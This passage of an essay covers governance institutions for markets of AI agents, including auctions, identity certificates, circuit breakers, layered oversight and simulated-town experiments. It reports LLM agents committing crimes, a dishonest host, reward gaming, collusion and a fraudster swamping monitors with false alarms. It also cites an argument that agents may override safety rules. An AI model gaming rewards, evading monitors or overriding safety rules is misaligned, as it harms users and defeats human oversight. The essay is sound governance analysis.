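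The executives disagree less than the headlines suggest, since none of them publicly argued for government by AI. Amodei's distinction is useful for a single car or a single drug, but it is harder to apply to a coordinator, because the task of routing every car in a city includes deciding who has to wait. The distinction also doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario consists largely of people delegating tasks one at a time, each for a good reason.

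The rivals call for human control but don't say which humans would have it. The operator who slowed the wide road and charged for the narrow one was a person, and drivers had no more say than they would have had under a machine. All four executives also lead companies, or parts of companies, that would sell such systems, so each has a commercial interest in how people answer the question.

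## Rules and institutions for economies of AI agents

In ordinary markets, contracts, courts and public registers limit what people can do to one another, although nobody runs the whole economy. Researchers have proposed similar institutions for AI agents and have tested a few of them. Such institutions could prevent some collusion and cascades, but somebody has to run them, so each creates a new opportunity for capture.

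### Designed markets and accidental ones

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, classifies markets of AI agents by whether somebody designed them or they grew as people started using agents, and by how easily money and problems can pass between them and the human economy. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| | Largely separate from the human economy | Open to it |
|---|---|---|
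| Designed | A test market where agents trade with play money | A city scheme where delivery robots bid for kerb space with credits their owners buy |
| Unplanned | Agents swapping computing time because they can't easily open bank accounts | Shopping agents using ordinary websites and ordinary money |

Tomašev and colleagues expect an unplanned market of AI agents, open to the human economy, unless people change course. A crash in such a market would hit people's savings directly. A completely sealed market would be safe but useless, because nobody could get anything out of it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider partial separation, for example through a currency that only agents use, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. These controls would slow a panic, but they might also start one if owners rushed to cash out before a limit was reached.

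No single company can keep a market separate. A firm that confined its agents to the agents' currency could lose business to rivals that didn't, so keeping the market separate is itself a social dilemma.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", an idea from the economist Mariana Mazzucato. A public body would choose a goal, such as reducing plastic waste, and the market would reward agents for contributing to it. They cite critics who say such missions tend to oversimplify problems, favour chosen industries and harm other goals. Agents might also earn the reward without doing the work, for instance by buying clean plastic and handing it in as waste. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier to coordinate than people, but this is far from certain, since copies of Claude couldn't trust one another to leave apples on a tree.

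### An auction with equal budgets

Tomašev and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin to protect people whose AI assistants are less capable. Dworkin imagined people dividing resources in an auction where everyone starts with the same amount of money. In the version for AI assistants, each user would get the same number of credits, and the assistants would bid for shared resources such as computing time. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover credits to their own.

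They don't settle on one type of auction. A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, is a natural candidate because it rewards honest bidding. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo have 100 credits each, and an hour of fast computing is worth 90 credits to Ann, 80 to Ben and 50 to Cleo.

1. If their assistants bid these amounts, Ann wins and pays 80.
2. A lower bid wouldn't reduce Ann's price, because Ben's bid sets it. If she bid less than 80, she would lose an hour that she could have had for less than it was worth to her.
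3. Ben could win only by bidding more than 90, and he would then pay 90 for something worth 80 to him.

If a second, identical hour then goes on sale, Ann no longer needs one, so Ben wins and pays Cleo's bid of 50. Ann has 20 credits left and Ben has 50, although they bought the same thing. Ann would prefer Ben's result, so the auction fails the envy test despite the equal budgets. A more capable assistant would have skipped the first sale on Ann's behalf. Ben would then have won the first hour and Ann the second, each for 50.

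The organiser could fix this by selling both hours together and charging each winner the highest losing bid, which is 50. Other inequalities would remain. If Cleo has a disability and must spend 60 credits on transport, she has only 40 for everything else. Dworkin proposed a kind of insurance for such cases. A rich user could buy computing time elsewhere with ordinary money and save the credits. As Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, more capable agents may also bid better or do more with what they win, and people without agents would need some other way to take part.

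The organiser could cheat too. After seeing Ann's bid of 90 in the first sale, it could invent a bid of 89 and charge her 89 instead of 80. Ann couldn't detect this unless she could check that the other bidder exists.

### Identity, liability and reputation

Tomašev and colleagues propose digital certificates that reveal any tampering. A marketplace could certify that a seller had completed 500 orders, and a buyer's agent could check the certificate before paying. Certificates that link agents to real people would also make Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many people, harder to carry out.

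The danger is already visible on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, an average of nearly 90 agents per person. In the auction, a person with 90 identities would start with 9,000 credits.

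Stronger checks include scanning people's irises or asking acquaintances to vouch for them. These checks reduce privacy and exclude anyone who can't or won't take part. A person short of money could sell their identity to somebody with many agents. Whoever issues the certificates also gains power. Tomašev and colleagues mention laws that would ban dealing with unregistered agents. Under such a law, a biased issuer could shut a competitor out of the market. Reid and colleagues note that nobody yet does for agents what Let's Encrypt does for websites, which is to issue free security certificates.

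Identity also matters for liability, because a victim has to know whose agent caused the damage. Even when that is known, the cause might be a flaw in the model, a bad instruction, an attack by another agent or an interaction in which no agent was clearly at fault. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as one accountable body, as the law treats a company. But a company has assets and directors, and agents that met in a market may share neither. A firm could also run its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with no money to avoid paying damages. Compulsory insurance would make that harder, though the cost would burden small firms most.

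A reputation system deters fraud without a court, but only if losing a good record would cost a seller more than the fraud would earn. Suppose a good record earns a seller an extra $10 on each of its next 100 sales. Losing the record would cost $1,000, which is enough to deter a $200 fraud but not a $5,000 one. Reid and colleagues warn of agents that build up trust and then cheat when the stakes are highest. Fake customers can also praise one another, and language models that summarise an agent's record tend to give praise too much weight. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, showing models a partner's record increased cooperation much less than enforceable contracts did. A good record also attracts customers, who leave more reviews, so honest newcomers may struggle to compete.

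### Speed limits and circuit breakers

Reid and colleagues describe how shopping assistants could destabilise an insurance market. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and thousands of assistants switch their users to it at once. It then raises its price, and they all move on to the next insurer. To reduce these swings, Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect.

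A delay gives people time to step in, but it may not stabilize the market. In the model of two parallel highways, traffic kept swinging between them because the app's effect lagged behind the traffic. If every assistant's switch took effect an hour late, insurers could go through the same cycle more slowly. Spreading the switches out over time seems safer, and it reduced price falls in Kohli's simulated stock market. Some customers would then wait longer for a better price.

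Limits on the volume of requests are simpler. In Anthropic's experiment with a crowded job system, agents sent about 20,000 requests for each job they got. A fee of a tenth of a cent per request would have added about $20 to the cost of each job, giving the agents' owners a reason to stop them. A limit on each agent's requests would be free for ordinary users, but an agent's owner could get round it by running more agents. Running more agents wouldn't avoid a fee, but a fee favours people who can easily pay, and the system's owner might set it too high.

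A circuit breaker stops activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. American stock exchanges pause trading when a leading share index falls by 7 or 13 per cent in a day, and close early if it falls by 20 per cent. In January 2016, China introduced a similar rule that closed its markets after a 7 per cent fall. The rule closed the markets on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it, partly because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before the next halt.

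Reid and colleagues advise keeping the thresholds for stopping a market secret from agents that might exploit them. But an insider who knew the threshold could profit from it, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the operator had stopped the market for a good reason. Reid and colleagues also point out that a failure can spread across several platforms, and that no single operator can halt such a failure. An operator that tried might not have legal protection if it interrupted other people's business.

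### Human control and a variety of models

People can't check thousands of trades a second, so Tomašev and colleagues propose three layers of oversight. Automated monitors look for suspicious activity, a second automated system can temporarily freeze an account, and human experts decide the hardest cases.

This system could still overwhelm the experts. If it sent them 500 cases a day and each took half an hour, reviewing them would take more than 30 full-time staff. A fraudster could set off thousands of false alarms to hide one real theft, much as the surge of requests from Waymo's cars delayed the urgent ones. A seller frozen by mistake loses business while waiting, so a competitor has a reason to file false complaints. The authority to halt agents is still worth having, but it needs enough staff, a quick appeal and a record of who used it.

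A rule requiring a variety of models to protect against correlated failure might force some users to accept a weaker model. It would also be hard to enforce because, as Reid and colleagues note, nobody can verify how many agents on the open internet depend on the same model. A company could satisfy the rule by selling one model under several names.

### What agents should know about each other

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested with ten language models whether agents trade better when they know what a product is worth to everyone else. In its double auctions, three buyers and three sellers each wanted to trade one unit. Each buyer had a value for the product and each seller had a cost. They all named a price at the same time and couldn't revise it. The auction then paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest,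 and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the buyer offered at least what the seller asked.

In one version, the agents knew only the ranking of buyers by value and of sellers by cost. In another, they also knew the exact values and costs. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that five of the models achieved.

| Model | Ranking only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|
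| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The auctions still matched suitable buyers and sellers, but many pairs demanded too much. Suppose a product is worth $90 to the buyer and costs the seller $50. If the buyer offers $80 and the seller asks for $60, they trade at $70 and share a gain of $40. If each knows the other's limit, the buyer may offer $55 while the seller asks for $85, so they don't trade and lose the $40 gain. This resembles Chicken, because each side does well by holding out only if the other gives way.

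These results don't justify secrecy in general, because the table compares exact figures with rankings, not with having no information. In another game, where two agents bartered two kinds of goods, exact figures lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent. With ten kinds of goods, exact figures helped nine of the ten models, because good trades were harder to find. The auction agents also had only one chance to set a price, whereas agents in a real market might learn from a failed sale.

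In a third game, a buyer and a seller bargained over one product. When Grok 4.7's agents had exact figures and up to six messages, sellers got 98.7 per cent of the gain if they made the first offer and 17.4 per cent if the buyer did. A marketplace that decided who made the first offer could therefore favour one side without hiding anything.

Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving exact figures to a mediator that looked for the trade with the largest total gain, which both agents then had to accept. This produced nearly the best possible results in their barter markets, but a dishonest mediator could sell the information. Tomašev and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that would let a buyer prove it has enough money without revealing its budget. Such privacy protects users from exploitation but may make it harder for a regulator to detect collusion.

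### A town with a dishonest host

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested what happens when the operator of a system cheats. The researchers built a simulated town where ten agents could work, talk, vote and commit four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. All the agents ran on one Grok model, because Grok agents had been especially violent in an earlier project called Emergence World. They registered their plans before each of four studies, which included 79 main runs.

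When the software blocked all four types of crime, the agents could not commit any, so the results for punishment are more informative. In five runs without enforcement, the agents committed 191 crimes. They committed 267 when punishment depended on witnesses and 260 when a signed record of every action could prove a report. Few victims reported anything, because they had to go to the police station. In a shorter study that let victims report from anywhere, the agents committed 154 crimes when punishment depended on witnesses and 118 when the signed record could be used.

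Punished agents typically committed another crime within an hour of game time. One agent, Anchor, committed most of these crimes. It had instructions to create conflict, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions didn't change its behaviour. But their own rough calculation suggests that the penalties were too weak to deter any agent. Intimidation earned 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. Victims reported about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was only about 69 points even if every report were proven. Victims would have had to report more than 38 per cent of crimes for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

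In the fourth study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the town. When this host was honest, no crimes took place. The researchers then programmed it to cheat. It allowed 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints about them and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against other organisations' agents. The victims kept complaining to the host, and nobody proposed expelling its agents.

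The same tricks failed when every organisation checked each action on its own computers. This is useful evidence that a system can work without a trusted operator, but the test was easy in some respects. The researchers had designed the system they were testing, and the agents had no way to attack it. An action took effect only if all the other organisations accepted it, which seems to give each one a veto. A dishonest organisation might use it to block a rival's legitimate work, but the cheating host in the study never tried. The researchers also didn't measure how much the restrictions burdened honest agents.

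Refusing actions can prevent theft but not tacit collusion, because changing a price is normally allowed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, whose governance graph reduced collusion between simulated firms, address this by changing incentives. In a separate theoretical paper, they extend the idea to AI agents in general. They argue that training can't guarantee good behaviour, because agents may acquire goals their developers didn't intend or override safety rules that obstruct them. They therefore propose using outside monitoring, rewards and penalties to make compliance each agent's best option.

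The experiment with simulated firms tested this only for collusion, and punishments in the town achieved little when most offences went unreported. The programs that monitor agents and impose penalties would also need an honest operator, or some way for others to check their decisions. There is even less evidence for the proposed agent currencies and mission economies, since *Virtual Agent Economies* is a conceptual paper that recommends trials.

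### What governments have done

The Australian government's industry department paid for the report by Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute and published it in August 2026. The report sorts systems by how much authority the agents' owners share. One organisation may run every agent, several may agree on common rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. A company can do less on its own as it moves towards the open internet. It may also reach that setting without noticing, for example if customers start sending their own agents to a chatbot it built for people.

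Much of the advice is practical. In one example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than $10,000. Checking again before the purchase, or allowing a cooling-off period, would prevent the loss.

The report is not binding and makes no policy recommendations. It points readers to guidance on AI agents from Singapore and from Australia's cybersecurity agency and its intelligence partners, including the United States and Britain. Some binding rules written for people and older programs, including competition law and stock exchanges' trading halts, already apply to agents' owners. Reid and colleagues say lawyers and regulators still have to work out how many general legal principles apply to agents' conduct.

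Companies are building some of these institutions themselves. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets shops and banks recognise when an AI agent, rather than the cardholder, has made a purchase. If such services spread, payment companies could decide which agents may trade, even though no government chose them for that role.

### Whether to design institutions in advance

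Reid and colleagues argue that identity systems, monitoring and ways to halt agents across platforms are cheaper to build now, and may be impossible to add once many agents depend on other arrangements. Email supports this argument, because its early designers included no reliable way to verify a sender and providers have spent decades adding protections against forged messages.

People who prefer to let institutions evolve can reply that nobody knows which rules will work. A disclosure rule written for GPT-6 Sol might harm users of Claude Sonnet 5, and both models will soon be out of date. The villagers Ostrom studied had generations to adjust their rules to local conditions. Stigler's work suggests that today's largest companies would shape any early rules to suit themselves.

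But the villagers knew one another and could change a rule that harmed them. Users of a dominant agent market may have neither advantage, and the agents in the simulated town did not try to remove a dishonest host's agents. Evolution can also favour whatever benefits the owners of the most agents. It is probably better to settle early only what is hard to add later: a way to trace an agent to its owner, records that more than one party keeps, and clear legal authority to halt agents. Markets could then try different auctions and disclosure rules, and drop the ones that fail.

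Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised trials, such as letting agents manage a university's energy grid or allocate water in a farming district. A trial with a few hundred agents could show whether an auction is fair, but it could easily miss a cascade that starts only with a million agents. Regulators would therefore have to keep monitoring the market as it grew, and keep the power to shrink it.
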